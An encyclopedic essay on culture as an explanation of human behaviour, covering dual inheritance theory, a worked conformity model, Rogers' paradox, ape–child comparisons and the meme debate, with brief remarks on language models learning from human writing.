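# Culture as an explanation of human behaviour, and whether it extends to artificial minds

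## What the claim says

Cultural explanations of human behaviour attribute what people do to ideas, skills, values and habits they learned from other people. They compete with explanations based on biology, personal experience and a person's own reasoning, but are often combined with them. Anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers have worked on cultural explanations, and since the 1970s one group of researchers has studied culture with tools adapted from evolutionary biology. The same ideas now appear in discussions of artificial intelligence because language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from a very large body of human writing.

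Jan Kulveit (2026) gives a simple example in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, an essay on what may happen to culture once AI systems help to spread it. Climbers in the Alps sometimes find a large cross on a summit three kilometres up. Biology makes people like good food and comfortable temperatures, but it is unclear why it would make them need crosses on mountain tops. Economists do not usually try to explain such things either. Kulveit thinks the crosses are very hard to explain without some notion of culture.

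The dates support him. *At cross purposes 1* (2016), a post on the mountaineering blog One Hundred Mountains, reports that 95.3% of the summit crosses put up in the Tyrol up to 1955 date from the twentieth century. Almost seven in ten of those went up in the decade after the Second World War. Neither human biology nor the mountains changed in that time. Circumstances did, and grief after a war may well explain why people wanted memorials. But it does not explain why they chose a cross on a peak, when people elsewhere in the world mark high places with cairns or prayer flags.

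The meaning of the crosses has also changed. DW's *Cross controversy* reports that some climbers still see a religious symbol, while others see a marker of the highest point and want a photograph with it to prove they got there. The example is convenient because a summit cross meets no obvious practical need. Farming and cooking are harder cases because hunger and common sense explain part of what people do.

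### The definition

Kelly and De Block (2022) report in *Culture and Cognitive Science* that two anthropologists had collected more than 150 definitions of culture by the middle of the twentieth century. Richerson and Boyd give a definition typical among researchers on cultural evolution in *Culture Is Essential*, the opening of their 2005 book *Not by Genes Alone*. They define culture as information that can affect a person's behaviour and that the person gets from other members of the same species through teaching, imitation or some other social route.

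Richerson and Boyd use "information" broadly to mean any mental state, conscious or not, that social learning has produced or altered and that affects behaviour. This includes beliefs, knowledge, skills, values and attitudes, even those that a person could not put into words.

The condition that culture must come from others of the same species excludes what people inherit through their genes and what they learn entirely on their own. Taken literally, it also excludes anything that passes between a person and a machine, which matters when someone applies the account to language models.

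The social route can be almost anything, and *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* lists laws, gossip, technology, scientific theories and rules of etiquette as examples. The definition does not require exact copying, so a person can accept it without believing in memes, cultural items that copy themselves from mind to mind much as genes copy themselves.

Culture in this sense belongs primarily to individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) contrasts the ability to make a Cornish pasty, which a particular person has, with "Cornish culture", a general description of what many people have. Researchers can then model how the mix of skills and beliefs in a population changes over time.

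### Is "information" too vague?

Critics object that "information", the central word of the definition, is unclear. Richerson and Boyd describe information as a mental state, yet later in the same book they allow that artefacts store some of it. In 1985 they had proposed a more physical definition, in which information lets low-energy causes have high-energy effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that science often does the reverse, since researchers train for years and use large resources to produce some writing on a page.

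Sperber and Claidière (2008), in *Defining and explaining culture*, make two further objections. The first is that information is abstract and causes nothing by itself. A picture of Madonna's face carries the same information on a computer screen, in an electronic file and on a CD jacket, but it affects people differently in each place. An explanation of why something spreads therefore has to consider its material form as well. The second is that the definition is too broad. If Helen tells John that the coffee is hot, John has acquired information from another human being and will act on it, but nobody would call that culture. Sperber and Claidière find no dividing line between this case and a myth that lasts for generations, only a range of cases such as a village rumour or a restaurant that becomes fashionable. They conclude that being cultural is a matter of degree.

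The usual reply is that a loose definition is useful because researchers can specify what they mean by information in the case they are studying and choose a model to suit it. The remark about mental states then describes where most culture is found. Kelly and De Block adopt a tighter definition from the philosopher Grant Ramsey, who requires that the information reproduce a behavioural trait and change it lastingly, which would exclude the coffee.

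The reply is good enough for most purposes. Someone counting how many sailors tie which knot doesn't need a general theory of information. The reply helps less when an argument depends on whether a book or a tool is itself part of culture or only a means of passing culture on. In that case, the writer has to state which view they are taking.

### Learning from others and learning alone

Individual learning is learning by dealing directly with the world, through trial and error or reasoning. Social learning is learning influenced by other people. A cook who follows a written recipe for Black Forest cake, or watches a parent bake one, is learning socially. A cook who burns the sponge and lowers the heat next time is learning individually.

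In practice, individual and social learning overlap. Other people built the oven, bred the wheat and laid out the kitchen, so even learning from a burnt sponge depends on them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich accepts this consequence of his definitions. Other researchers say learning involves social transmission only when contact between two people makes one behave more like the other. By this narrower test, learning from the burnt sponge counts as individual learning.

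A cultural variant is one of several competing versions of an idea, skill, value or practice, such as one of the many recipes for Black Forest cake. In Kulveit's account, some recipes do better because they taste better or use local ingredients, and some because they are easier to pass on; lately it may also help if the cake photographs well. He also points out that no recipe is millions of words long and none kills the cook, which are limits people rarely notice.

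Variants also change as they spread. Sperber and Claidière imagine a foreign stew arriving in a new place, where cooks adjust the proportions without much thought until most of them are making something closer to the local cuisine. One of the main disagreements in the field is over how much of a tradition people copy and how much they rebuild from what they already know.

Cumulative culture is knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one person could discover alone. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, set four minimum conditions:

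- someone changes a behaviour, or what the behaviour produces;
- others learn the change socially;
- the change improves performance;
- the cycle repeats, so that one improvement follows another.

Plenty of social learning fails this test. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs supplied by experimenters, but the habit does not develop further. Fashions in first names change without improving. The knowledge the !Kung San need to live in the Kalahari is a much stronger case. They have to know which plants are edible, how to find water, how to track game and how to make arrow poison. Boyd and Richerson argue that no individual could invent such a body of knowledge alone. Mesoudi and Thornton note that some researchers concentrate instead on traditions that a single person could invent or reconstruct unaided, and think accumulation explains less of human diversity than its proponents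 suppose.

### What individual psychology can do by itself

The rival to a cultural explanation is one based on individual psychology alone, which covers a person's evolved dispositions (tendencies produced by natural selection), experiences and reasoning. It can even explain some differences between groups, because the same evolved minds may respond differently to different surroundings, a possibility researchers call evoked culture.

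Many plants contain poisons, and natural selection has made these taste bitter to animals that might eat them, including humans. But some bitter substances, such as the salicylic acid in willow bark, have medical uses, and people take them despite the taste. Richerson and Boyd explain this by the spread of a belief: an observant healer discovered what the plant could do, and others adopted the idea. The whole population's behaviour changed, although its genes and sense of taste did not. Individual learning can explain the healer's discovery, but not why people who discovered nothing themselves take the medicine.

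Most cases are less clear-cut, and researchers often argue for culture by exclusion. Kelly and De Block describe how researchers try to rule out other explanations, such as genetic differences or the local ecology, and attribute the remaining pattern to culture. The strength of this argument depends on which alternatives they consider. Under a broad definition of culture, an explanation that appeals to laws or institutions is already cultural because these are passed on socially, even though it may seem to be an alternative.

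### Three claims under one name

People who say that culture explains behaviour may have any of three things in mind.

The most modest version of the claim is that much of the content of a person's mind, from the words of a language to ideas about honour or the right way to cook a stew, came from other people. Richerson and Boyd hold that groups with different cultures behave differently mostly because their members have acquired different skills, beliefs and values.

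A bolder claim is that other people supply some of our mental processes, as well as the material those processes work on. Reading is the easiest example, since everyone who can read learned to from other people. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes much further. According to *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations*, her view that cultural evolution can change how cognition works sets her apart. In her account, infants start with a modest genetic kit, and capacities such as imitation develop from it with the help of the people around them. Many researchers who accept that culture supplies the content of thought reject this bolder claim. Mark Stanford (2019) observes in *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* that they assume the ability to imitate must be innate before culture can begin.

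The remaining claim is that culture is a cause of behaviour in its own right, with a history that facts about individuals do not determine. On this view, a researcher who knew the genes, surroundings and reasoning abilities of everyone in a valley today still could not work out their customs, because those also depend on what earlier people happened to do and pass on.

The cross on the Piz Buin, the highest mountain in Vorarlberg, Austria, illustrates this. When a replacement went up in 2012, hardly anyone knew anything about the old cross, and people assumed it dated from the 1950s or 1960s. The University of Innsbruck's *Crusade on the Piz Buin* recounts how the historian Michael Kasper found the real story in a 1936 newspaper. A Catholic youth organisation had put up the cross as a sign that Austria would remain Christian in spite of the National Socialists and the Communists. Conservationists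 complained at the time that it spoiled the landscape. Kasper remarks that nobody today would think a summit cross looks out of place. People in Vorarlberg kept putting crosses on summits after they had forgotten the political quarrel that helped to establish the practice there.

Individuals can explain the cross, but they are individuals from the past. Eighteen young men carried it up the mountain in 1936, and many of their reasons for doing so had come from other people. Whether a tradition is anything more than such a chain of past individuals is a separate dispute.

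Stanford reports a more general argument from Boyd for the causal claim. If people intelligently designed their customs to suit present conditions, their ancestors' practices should matter little. But studies that trace customs along the family trees of related peoples have found that ancestry often matters a great deal, even where local conditions seem to favour different customs. Stanford sums this up by calling the shadow of history "long, but finite".

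Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another. People might fill their minds with borrowed ideas but revise them so quickly that history had little lasting effect. The claim about content would then be true, but the causal claim would be mostly false. The summit crosses are relevant to content and history, but not to the machinery of thought, since a climber needs no special way of thinking to put up a cross.

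### What is not in dispute

Serious scholars on both sides accept that minds need biology and that people learn from one another. Alfred Kroeber, an anthropologist who wanted to explain culture by culture rather than by human biology, still granted that culture must conform to the frame of the human organism. Mesoudi and Thornton report that some evolutionary psychologists think culture plays no meaningful part in making human behaviour diverse. Those psychologists can still accept that people learn from one another, because their claim is about what makes people differ.

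The dispute is over how much each factor explains, and this may vary from one behaviour to the next. Richerson and Boyd, who put as much weight on culture as anyone, give the example of doorways, which in many cultures are usually a little higher than a person's head because the human skull has many pain sensors.

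## Culture as a second system of inheritance

People inherit genes from two parents. Joseph Henrich, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson argue that people also inherit skills, beliefs and values from many others, and that this second inheritance evolves alongside the first and sometimes against it. Researchers call this view dual inheritance theory. Mesoudi (2024), in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, traces its foundations to two mathematical books of the 1980s, one by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman and the other by Boyd and Richerson.

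Human genes pass only from parent to child. Culture can also pass from older people to younger ones outside the family, or between people of the same generation. It changes faster when people learn from their own generation than when they learn only from their parents. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, note that young chimpanzees who learn foraging skills from others learn them almost entirely from their mothers. Human children first learn from their parents and playmates, but later look for skilled adults outside the family.

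### Population thinking

Richerson and Boyd take their method from Darwin. He thought of a species as a population whose members carry different inherited traits, whereas earlier naturalists had thought of it as a fixed type, like a chemical element. He explained changes in the species by what happened to its members in their daily lives. Richerson and Boyd apply this approach, which they call population thinking, to ideas.

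Their example of willow bark, a bitter medicine, shows how this works. A man recovers after taking the bark and tells his brother. A mother gives it to her child, who remembers it thirty years later. Another patient tells people it is useless after it fails to help him. If slightly more people take up the belief each year than drop it, most of the population will eventually hold it. To explain the change, a researcher has to track how common the belief is and what causes it to spread or decline.

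Some of these processes resemble natural selection and some do not. A healer who improves a dose by trial and error and then teaches it to others passes on something she acquired during her life. Darwin thought offspring could inherit acquired bodily changes too. He was wrong about bodies, but Richerson and Boyd think his "inherited habits" were very close to human culture.

### What people copy and whom they copy

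If people copied at random, the mix of variants in a large population would hardly change. In practice they have transmission biases, which are regular tendencies in what or whom they copy. "Bias" is a statistical term here and does not imply a mistake.

Some biases depend on the content of the variant. *Formalising prestige bias* gives the example of a learner who prefers larger tennis rackets, whoever owns them. People may also pick up emotional material, or information about social relationships, more readily than other kinds. Other biases depend on who holds the variant. Learners tend to copy prestigious people, or people who resemble themselves. Conformity depends only on how common a variant is.

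Richerson and Boyd expect people to judge cultural variants by their content when they can, and to copy the majority or prestigious people when they cannot tell which variant is best. These rules of thumb save effort, but they can go wrong. Prestige bias may lead people to compete in display, and Mesoudi compares the enormous mansions that result to peacocks' tails.

The effect of selective copying also depends on how many variants each learner sees. When an innovation is new, few people can compare it with the old way, so selective copying does little to spread it. Individual learning matters most at that stage, because people who work something out for themselves provide the examples that others later choose between.

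### The conformity model

Conformity is the simplest of these biases to describe mathematically. *Model 5*, part of an online tutorial on modelling cultural evolution, derives the standard equation, which comes from Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book.

Suppose a practice has two variants, A and B, and a share *p* of the population follows A. Each newcomer observes three people picked at random, the smallest number that can split into a majority and a minority. If all three follow the same variant, the newcomer adopts it. If two follow A, someone who copied one of the three at random would adopt A with probability 2/3. A conformist adopts it with probability 2/3 + *D*/3, where *D* is the strength of conformity, from 0 (none) to 1 (always follow the majority). If only one follows A, the conformist adopts it with probability 1/3 − *D*/3.

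The next step is to work out how often each combination occurs. Three followers of A turn up with probability *p*³, exactly two with probability 3*p*²(1−*p*), and exactly one with probability 3*p*(1−*p*)². Multiplying each of these by the chance of adopting A, and adding the results, gives A's share in the next generation, *p′*:

*p′* = *p* + *D* · *p*(1−*p*)(2*p*−1)

The term (2*p*−1) sets the direction of change. It is positive when more than half the population follows A and negative when fewer than half do. With *D* = 0.3 and a starting share of 60%, the share rises by 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0144 in one generation, to 61.4%. Each generation therefore starts from a larger majority than the last.

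| Generation | A starts at 60% | A starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.4% | 38.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| 10 | 82.8% | 17.2% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Even if the two populations had the same genes, surroundings and learning rule, they would end up with opposite traditions because of where they started. In theory, a population split exactly in half stays that way, but any small accident moves it towards one tradition or the other. *Model 5* includes simulations of this case with 1,000 individuals and the strongest possible conformity. Some runs ended with everyone following A and others with everyone following B. The average over all the runs stayed near 50%, so the average alone does not show the effect of conformity.

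Conformity has a stricter meaning here than in everyday use. If 60% of people follow A and a newcomer adopts it with a probability of exactly 60%, *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* notes that social psychologists would probably still call this conformity. But this kind of copying leaves the shares unchanged. To conform in the stricter sense, the newcomer must adopt A with a probability above 60%. Even a slight excess eventually carries the more common variant to fixation, the point at which everyone has it.

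In Solomon Asch's classic experiments, people matched the lengths of lines. *The illusion of conformity* recounts that they erred less than 1% of the time when alone, but over a third went along with a group of actors who all gave the same wrong answer. The experiments showed that a majority can sway people, but not that its influence is out of proportion to its size. People who learn independently may also reach the same answer and look like conformists. *Model 5* cites three later experimental studies, from 2008 to 2020, as evidence that majorities do have disproportionate influence.

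The equation also covers only a choice between two variants, but many opinions lie along a scale. Earlier models treated conformity on a scale as a preference for the average, which can be a position nobody holds, as when half the population is far to the left and half far to the right. In *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026) modelled people as favouring clusters of common opinions instead. Their model fitted data on human decisions better under many conditions, and in simulations it often moved populations towards the extremes faster.

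The basic model is also limited because it assumes that neither variant works better than the other. A clearly superior practice can spread from a small minority if people prefer it strongly enough to outweigh conformity. History should therefore matter most where the variants are about equally good, as with which side of the road to drive on, or where people cannot easily tell which is better.

### Practices that nobody fully understands

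The second situation may be common. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by leaching and toasting it for a long time. Richerson and Boyd, citing Henrich, note that even amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the long term.

A cook who wants to save work might shorten the process to the point where the bitterness just disappears. This is a sensible experiment, but it would mislead her, because no sign of her mistake would appear for a long time. A cook who follows the whole procedure because her mother did will be healthier, even if she doesn't know what the later steps are for. Researchers call such a practice causally opaque, meaning that its users cannot see how it produces its benefits.

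Somebody still had to develop the procedure. Richerson and Boyd attribute such developments to cumulative culture, which requires only ordinary intelligence from the people who invent and choose in each generation. Even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of inferior designs, and experimenters have since tested whether people can improve a wheel without understanding it. This does not fully explain manioc processing, because people cannot choose the better procedure if they cannot see which one is better. It is plausible, though undocumented, that they copied the habits of healthy households and picked up thorough processing along with everything else.

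Cases of lost European explorers support the same argument by showing how people fare without local knowledge. In *Culture*, a post for the Leakey Foundation, Boyd describes Sir John Franklin's 1845 expedition to find the Northwest Passage. Franklin was an experienced Arctic traveller and his expedition was large and well equipped, but the ice held his ship for two winters and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Central Inuit had lived and raised children in the same region for at least 700 years. Boyd concludes that the British lacked what the Inuit had learned from earlier generations, such as how to find food there.

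Franklin's men were probably no less intelligent than the Inuit, and they had every reason to think hard. But the comparison is not controlled. A crew of 129 in one place needs far more game than a small hunting party, and the men had little time to experiment before they weakened. Their deaths also don't show how the Inuit acquired their knowledge. Steven Pinker, who thinks individual reasoning matters much more to human success, can accept that the Inuit inherited their techniques and add that clever people invented them.

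### Comparing children with apes

If humans owe their success to learning from one another, young children should surpass other apes in social skills before they surpass them in much else. If humans are simply more intelligent, children should be ahead in all cognitive skills. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions against each other in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*.

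Researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa or a care centre in Indonesia. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a suitable tool. The other six concerned social skills, such as following someone's gaze, understanding what a person was trying to do, or solving a problem after watching a demonstration. Each participant took three to five hours to complete all 16 tasks, spread over several days.

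| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks as a whole, and much worse at using a stick. On the social tasks they scored about twice as high as either ape species, and the gap was widest in learning from a demonstration. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich would expect this pattern.

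However, the widest gap between children and apes comes from only three trials per participant, and a human gave the demonstrations. Herrmann and colleagues also note that children beat the apes on three of the four tasks about physical causes, all except the one that required handling a tool. The distinctively human ability might therefore be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

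*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* raises a more basic problem. In the comparisons it reviews, the apes were in cages and the children were not, and the groups also differed in age at testing, preparation for the task and how researchers selected them. Herrmann and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism by measuring how boldly each participant approached unfamiliar people and objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and boldness was unrelated to the apes' social scores. This makes discomfort a less likely explanation, but it does not remove the effect of a barrier or a different upbringing.

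The equal scores on the physical tasks are also open to question. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, and the results were largely similar to those for apes. If the tests hardly distinguish monkeys from apes, they may also miss real differences between apes and children.

The experiment is good evidence that human toddlers are unusually quick to learn from people. It is weaker evidence that natural selection gave them a special ability to do so, because the children had already been talking for about a year and had spent their whole lives among people who taught them things.

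### Rogers' paradox

A species that does a lot of copying need not benefit from it, as the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988). He imagined a species called the snerdwump, which lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps learn individually, which takes time and exposes them to danger but always leads them to the right behaviour. The others copy a random member of the previous generation, which avoids the time and danger but may leave them with outdated behaviour.

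Let *w* be the basic fitness of a snerdwump, meaning roughly the number of offspring it can expect, and *b* the benefit of behaving correctly. Individual learning uses up a share *c* of that benefit, so an individual learner's fitness is *w* + *b*(1−*c*), whatever the others do. A copier's fitness depends on the share of copiers in the population, *q*, and on the chance *u* that something disturbs the environment in a given generation:

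fitness of a copier = *w* + *b*(1−*q*)(1−*u*) / (1 − *q*(1−*u*))

The formula follows from tracing a copied behaviour back to the individual learner who discovered it. The more copiers there are, the older that discovery is likely to be, and the more likely it is that the environment has changed since.

In Rogers' illustration, *w* and *b* are both 1, *c* is 0.9 and *u* is 0.8. An individual learner then has a fitness of 1.1. The first copier does better, at 1.2, because everyone around it has fresh information. If everyone copied, nobody would be checking the environment and fitness would fall to 1.0. Copying therefore spreads until about 56% of the population copies, when the two strategies do equally well. Everyone then has a fitness of 1.1, the same as before copying appeared.

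*Model 18*, from the same tutorial as *Model 5*, compares the copiers to birds that follow others to food instead of searching for it. Both benefit from what others find but contribute nothing new. The result became known as Rogers' paradox because it conflicts with the common belief that culture explains the success of the human species.

Rogers' paradox can be resolved by letting each individual learn in more than one way. *Model 18* reproduces a solution that Magnus Enquist and colleagues published in 2007. Their "critical learners" copy first, and try to learn for themselves only if what they copied fails. They replace both pure copiers and pure individual learners, and the population's average fitness rises, because most of them copy the right behaviour without the effort of working it out, and the rest correct their mistakes before the next generation copies them. *When does selection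 favor learning from the old?* adds people of different ages to Rogers' model and finds that the paradox remains. Culture raises average fitness only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate.

This solution depends on critical learners noticing when a copied behaviour fails, and a cook who under-processes manioc may not notice for years. For such opaque practices, people need some indirect sign of quality, such as the health or success of the person they copy. Without transmission biases, the theory would therefore have trouble explaining the cases where copying is supposed to be most valuable.

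Richerson and Boyd add that even a fast-changing environment need not favour individual learning. They describe Ice Age climates that could have shifted within a century from something like present-day Madrid's to something like Scandinavia's. A few lucky or clever individuals would find ways to cope, others would copy them, and the next generation could add improvements. A population that mostly imitates, with a little individual learning, can therefore adapt further than one in which everybody starts from scratch.

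### Culture as an ultimate cause

Biologists distinguish between proximate and ultimate causes of behaviour. The proximate cause of a goose flying south is that shortening days alter its hormones. The ultimate cause is that geese that wintered in milder places left more offspring. Many evolutionary social scientists regard culture as only a proximate cause. In their view, natural selection built the minds that learn, and by learning, those minds do what they evolved to do.

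Richerson and Boyd agree that this would be right if evolved psychology alone shaped culture, but they argue that the consequences of what people learn shape it too. People resemble those they learned from, and what they have learned affects how long they live, how successful they become and how many children they have. These outcomes affect who is available to teach the next generation and whom its members want to copy. Cultural variants that help their holders survive, succeed or attract imitators will therefore become more common, even if nobody's genes change. Richerson and Boyd explain the culture of honour partly in this way, since herders in lawless places who did not defend their animals tended to fall victim to thieves.

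The same process can work between groups. If groups with strong norms of solidarity survive more often than groups without them, solidarity will tend to spread, unless people's evolved preference for themselves and their relatives outweighs this effect.

Culture can work against genetic interest. Beliefs that bring prestige and economic success in modern societies may also lead people to have fewer children. A couple that raises one child instead of three passes on fewer genes. But if the partners are admired teachers or managers and persuade two of other people's children to adopt their outlook, that outlook spreads even as their genes become less common. Natural selection cannot easily remove such beliefs, because the tendency to copy successful people is useful in many other ways.

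*Culture Is Essential* gives no figures for this example, which also has a rival explanation. Evolved desires for status and comfort may have led to more children in the past and may lead to fewer now that long careers and contraception are common. Both accounts predict that successful people will have small families. To separate them, researchers would need to compare people with similar income, education and access to contraception whose admired acquaintances have families of different sizes. If their own family sizes follow those of the people they admire, copying is part of the explanation.

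Rogers' model also bears on this dispute, because selection gives the snerdwumps culture without making them any fitter. Some sociobiologists, who explain social behaviour by natural selection on genes, had argued that if culture tended to reduce fitness, selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for it. They inferred that social scientists could ignore cultural transmission and assume that behaviour serves genetic interests. The snerdwumps are a counterexample to this argument. Rogers was equally critical of the opposite view, that biology constrains culture too weakly to matter. He concluded that neither side could win on general principles, and the strength of the constraint may differ from one behaviour to another.

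The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an objection from Elliott Sober. Cultural selection depends on what people find attractive and whom they admire, and these often depend on their society's history. Explaining why a community admires lawyers more than farmers therefore requires studying that history, and adding that the lawyers' habits were "selected" may explain very little more. The objection has some force against explanations of single episodes but less against the conformity model, where even someone who knew exactly how each person learned would need the calculation to see that the same rule leads to opposite traditions.

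Richerson and Boyd also think culture has changed human genes. Adults in many populations with a long history of dairying can digest milk, an ability that is rarer elsewhere. The usual explanation is that dairying gave the relevant genes an advantage. Richerson and Boyd extend this reasoning to temperament. If early communities punished people who were too belligerent to follow cooperative rules, the genes of more docile people would have become more common, which would have made stricter rules possible. They present this as a conjecture, and it is much harder to test than the history of milk drinking.

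## Ideas as replicators that use people to spread

Richerson and Boyd think people evolved to learn from one another because it usually helped them, even though it also lets some harmful habits spread. The meme view does not assume that a cultural habit has to help anyone. In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) was dissatisfied with fellow Darwinians who looked for a biological advantage in human customs, and proposed that a custom may have evolved as it did "simply because it is advantageous to itself".

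### What a replicator is

A replicator is something that produces copies of itself, directly or with the help of its surroundings. If the copies sometimes vary, and some variants produce more copies than others, those variants become more common. Genes are the familiar example. Dawkins argued that human culture contains another replicator, which he called the meme, from a Greek root for imitation. His examples include tunes, catchphrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots.

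Successful replicators last a long time, produce many copies or produce accurate ones. Dawkins thought the number of copies mattered much more than how long any single copy lasts. One person's memory of the tune of "Auld Lang Syne" dies with that person, but other copies of the tune survive. Memes compete mainly for people's time and attention, and also for things like newspaper space and library shelves.

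Celibate priests could spread their way of life without having children, much as admired teachers with small families can spread theirs. Dawkins supposes, for the sake of argument, that marriage takes up so much of a priest's time that he has less influence over his parishioners. Celibate priests would then persuade more boys to follow them. He makes a similar point about hellfire, a frightening idea that people remember and pass on, and doubts that priests were clever enough to have designed it.

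Dawkins gives the example of "Auld Lang Syne". Robert Burns wrote "for auld lang syne", but almost everyone now sings "for the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suggests that the *s* and *k* of "sake" stand out in a crowded room, so a child who doesn't know the words picks them up. The new version can spread this way even if nobody prefers it or gains anything from it. This is a guess, but he proposed testing it by having a few people sing "God saves our gracious Queen" to see whether the extra *s* caught on.

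"Selfish" is therefore shorthand. An idea has no wishes, and many ideas spread because they are useful to the people who adopt them.

### Blackmore and Dennett

The psychologist Susan Blackmore took the view further in her 1999 book *The Meme Machine*. In *Gene and Meme*, Blackmore (2018) defines a meme as whatever people imitate. Once our ancestors could imitate well enough, she argues, memes began to evolve for their own benefit and people became the machines that copied them. As people had more to imitate, they needed bigger brains. Blackmore thinks these brains were a burden and language began as a parasite, though it later became useful, whereas most theories treat both as adaptations that helped human genes.

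Blackmore finds support in experiments on children and apes. A demonstrator opened a box containing a reward, using some necessary actions and some pointless ones. When the box was transparent, so that the pointless actions were easy to spot, chimpanzees left them out but children still copied them. In a similar study, none of 46 bonobos copied the irrelevant actions. Blackmore argues that memes could evolve in their own direction only if people copied this indiscriminately. But indiscriminate copying would also help a child learn a practice whose steps work for reasons that are hard to see, such as processing bitter manioc. The experiments therefore fit Richerson and Boyd's theory as well as hers.

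In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes how memes have changed over time. In a Big Think video about it, he compares the first memes to cold viruses. They were catchy habits that could spread without doing any good, as long as they did not do too much harm. Useful habits later gained an advantage, and people have only recently set out to design memes. According to *Mental Evolution*, Rathkopf's 2017 review of the book, Dennett calls this change "de-Darwinizing" because blind selection matters less as people come to understand and direct their culture.

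### The crew and the ship

*What if memes are common in highly capable minds?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) sums up the view by comparing memes in people to sailors on ships in the age of sail. Where a ship will go is easier to predict from whether its crew is French or English, and whether they are merchants, pirates or soldiers, than from the size of its hold or the number of its cannon ports. The ship's design partly explains how it got its crew, but soldiers often sailed ships with large holds, and the English sailed ships built in France. The crew depends mostly on the ship's earlier encounters with other crews, such as fights and payments in port.

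The ideas a person holds are therefore the main basis for predicting what they will do. How they came to hold those ideas depends mainly on how their earlier ideas affected their response to new ones. Genes, nutrition and age also matter, but less.

Kokotajlo, who was mainly interested in what the meme view would imply for AI, contrasts it with the view of a capable agent as pursuing its own goals. For example, an accountant who wants a comfortable life might join a strict religious order. If her goals are stable, encountering the order can change her plans but not what she ultimately wants, so the order must offer something she already wanted. If the meme view is right, the encounter can change the goal itself, and the order's teaching will then be a better guide to her behaviour than her earlier wishes. The outcome may also depend on which ideas she encountered first, and she may recruit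 others at the expense of things she used to care about.

A defender of stable goals can reply that a convert who joins a religious order always wanted to belong somewhere. This wish may help to predict who converts, but it is little help in predicting which order she will join or what she will do there. Whitmeyer, a critic of Dennett, denies that memes largely create us as persons. Kokotajlo offers an analogy but no data, and how much memes explain probably depends on the behaviour. For example, someone's religion predicts what they do on a holy day much better than it predicts how quickly they lose their temper.

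The analogy is also misleading in one respect, because people often alter an idea as they take it in, whereas sailors remain the same people when they change ships.

### Do people copy ideas or rebuild them?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses cakes to illustrate the problem. A guest who tastes a cake made from a secret family recipe and tries to bake one like it will probably end up with a different recipe. Another guest may eat a slice of Victoria sponge and then bake one from a recipe they already knew. In both cases the first cake caused the second, but the second recipe is not a copy of the first.

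Dan Sperber argues in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that a chain of causes can link very similar items without any memetic inheritance. He thinks most culture spreads this way, as people reconstruct what they encounter and their versions drift towards certain forms, which he calls attractors. Scott Atran's *The Trouble with Memes* likewise treats accurate transmission of cultural information as the exception.

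Sperber's best-known example compares what happens when people copy a scribble and a slightly imperfect five-pointed star. When each person copies the previous person's attempt, the scribble gets steadily further from the original, while the star tends towards a proper one because people recognise the shape. According to Blackmore, Sperber concludes that people are not really copying the star. Dawkins thinks the example shows how copying becomes accurate, since knowing the shape lets people correct one another's slips.

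Dennett makes the same reply about words, his favourite memes. Listeners fit what they hear to the nearest sounds of their own language, so "dog" remains "dog" in any accent. In *Comment on “Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?”* (2020), Dennett adds that this lets people pass on messages they do not fully understand. He also counts cases like the sponge cake as transmission, because the first cake helped to produce another of the same type.

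The reply works well for words and spelling, but it means accepting that the accuracy comes from what the learner already knows. If that knowledge is cultural, as spelling is, a defender of memes can say that one meme helps to preserve another. But if it comes from how all human minds work, the stability has a psychological explanation.

### Ideas with many parents

A new copy of a gene comes from one earlier copy, but ideas are rarely so easy to trace. The philosopher William Wimsatt points out that the number of sources can change from one case to the next. Someone may come to believe in God through one charismatic preacher, two parents or a whole community of believers. What people copy can also change. A potter may reproduce an accidental variation in someone's plan for a pot, in their hand movements or in the finished pot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that culture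 is unlikely to have anything close to Mendel's laws of inheritance, which depend on genes being separate units.

Blackmore replies that Dawkins wanted to show that genes were only one kind of replicator, and that the comparison with genes was never the point. Another kind of replicator may work quite differently. Some cultural items also have clear lineages. For example, a factory makes DVDs of a film from one master, so a scratch on one disc does not affect the next.

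This is compatible with cultural evolution, but it weakens the view that ideas make copies of themselves. If a belief came from twenty neighbours, nobody can say which neighbour's belief was copied, but researchers can still count how many people hold it. The conformity model tracks that number, even though every newcomer in the model learns from three people at once.

### Can culture be divided into units?

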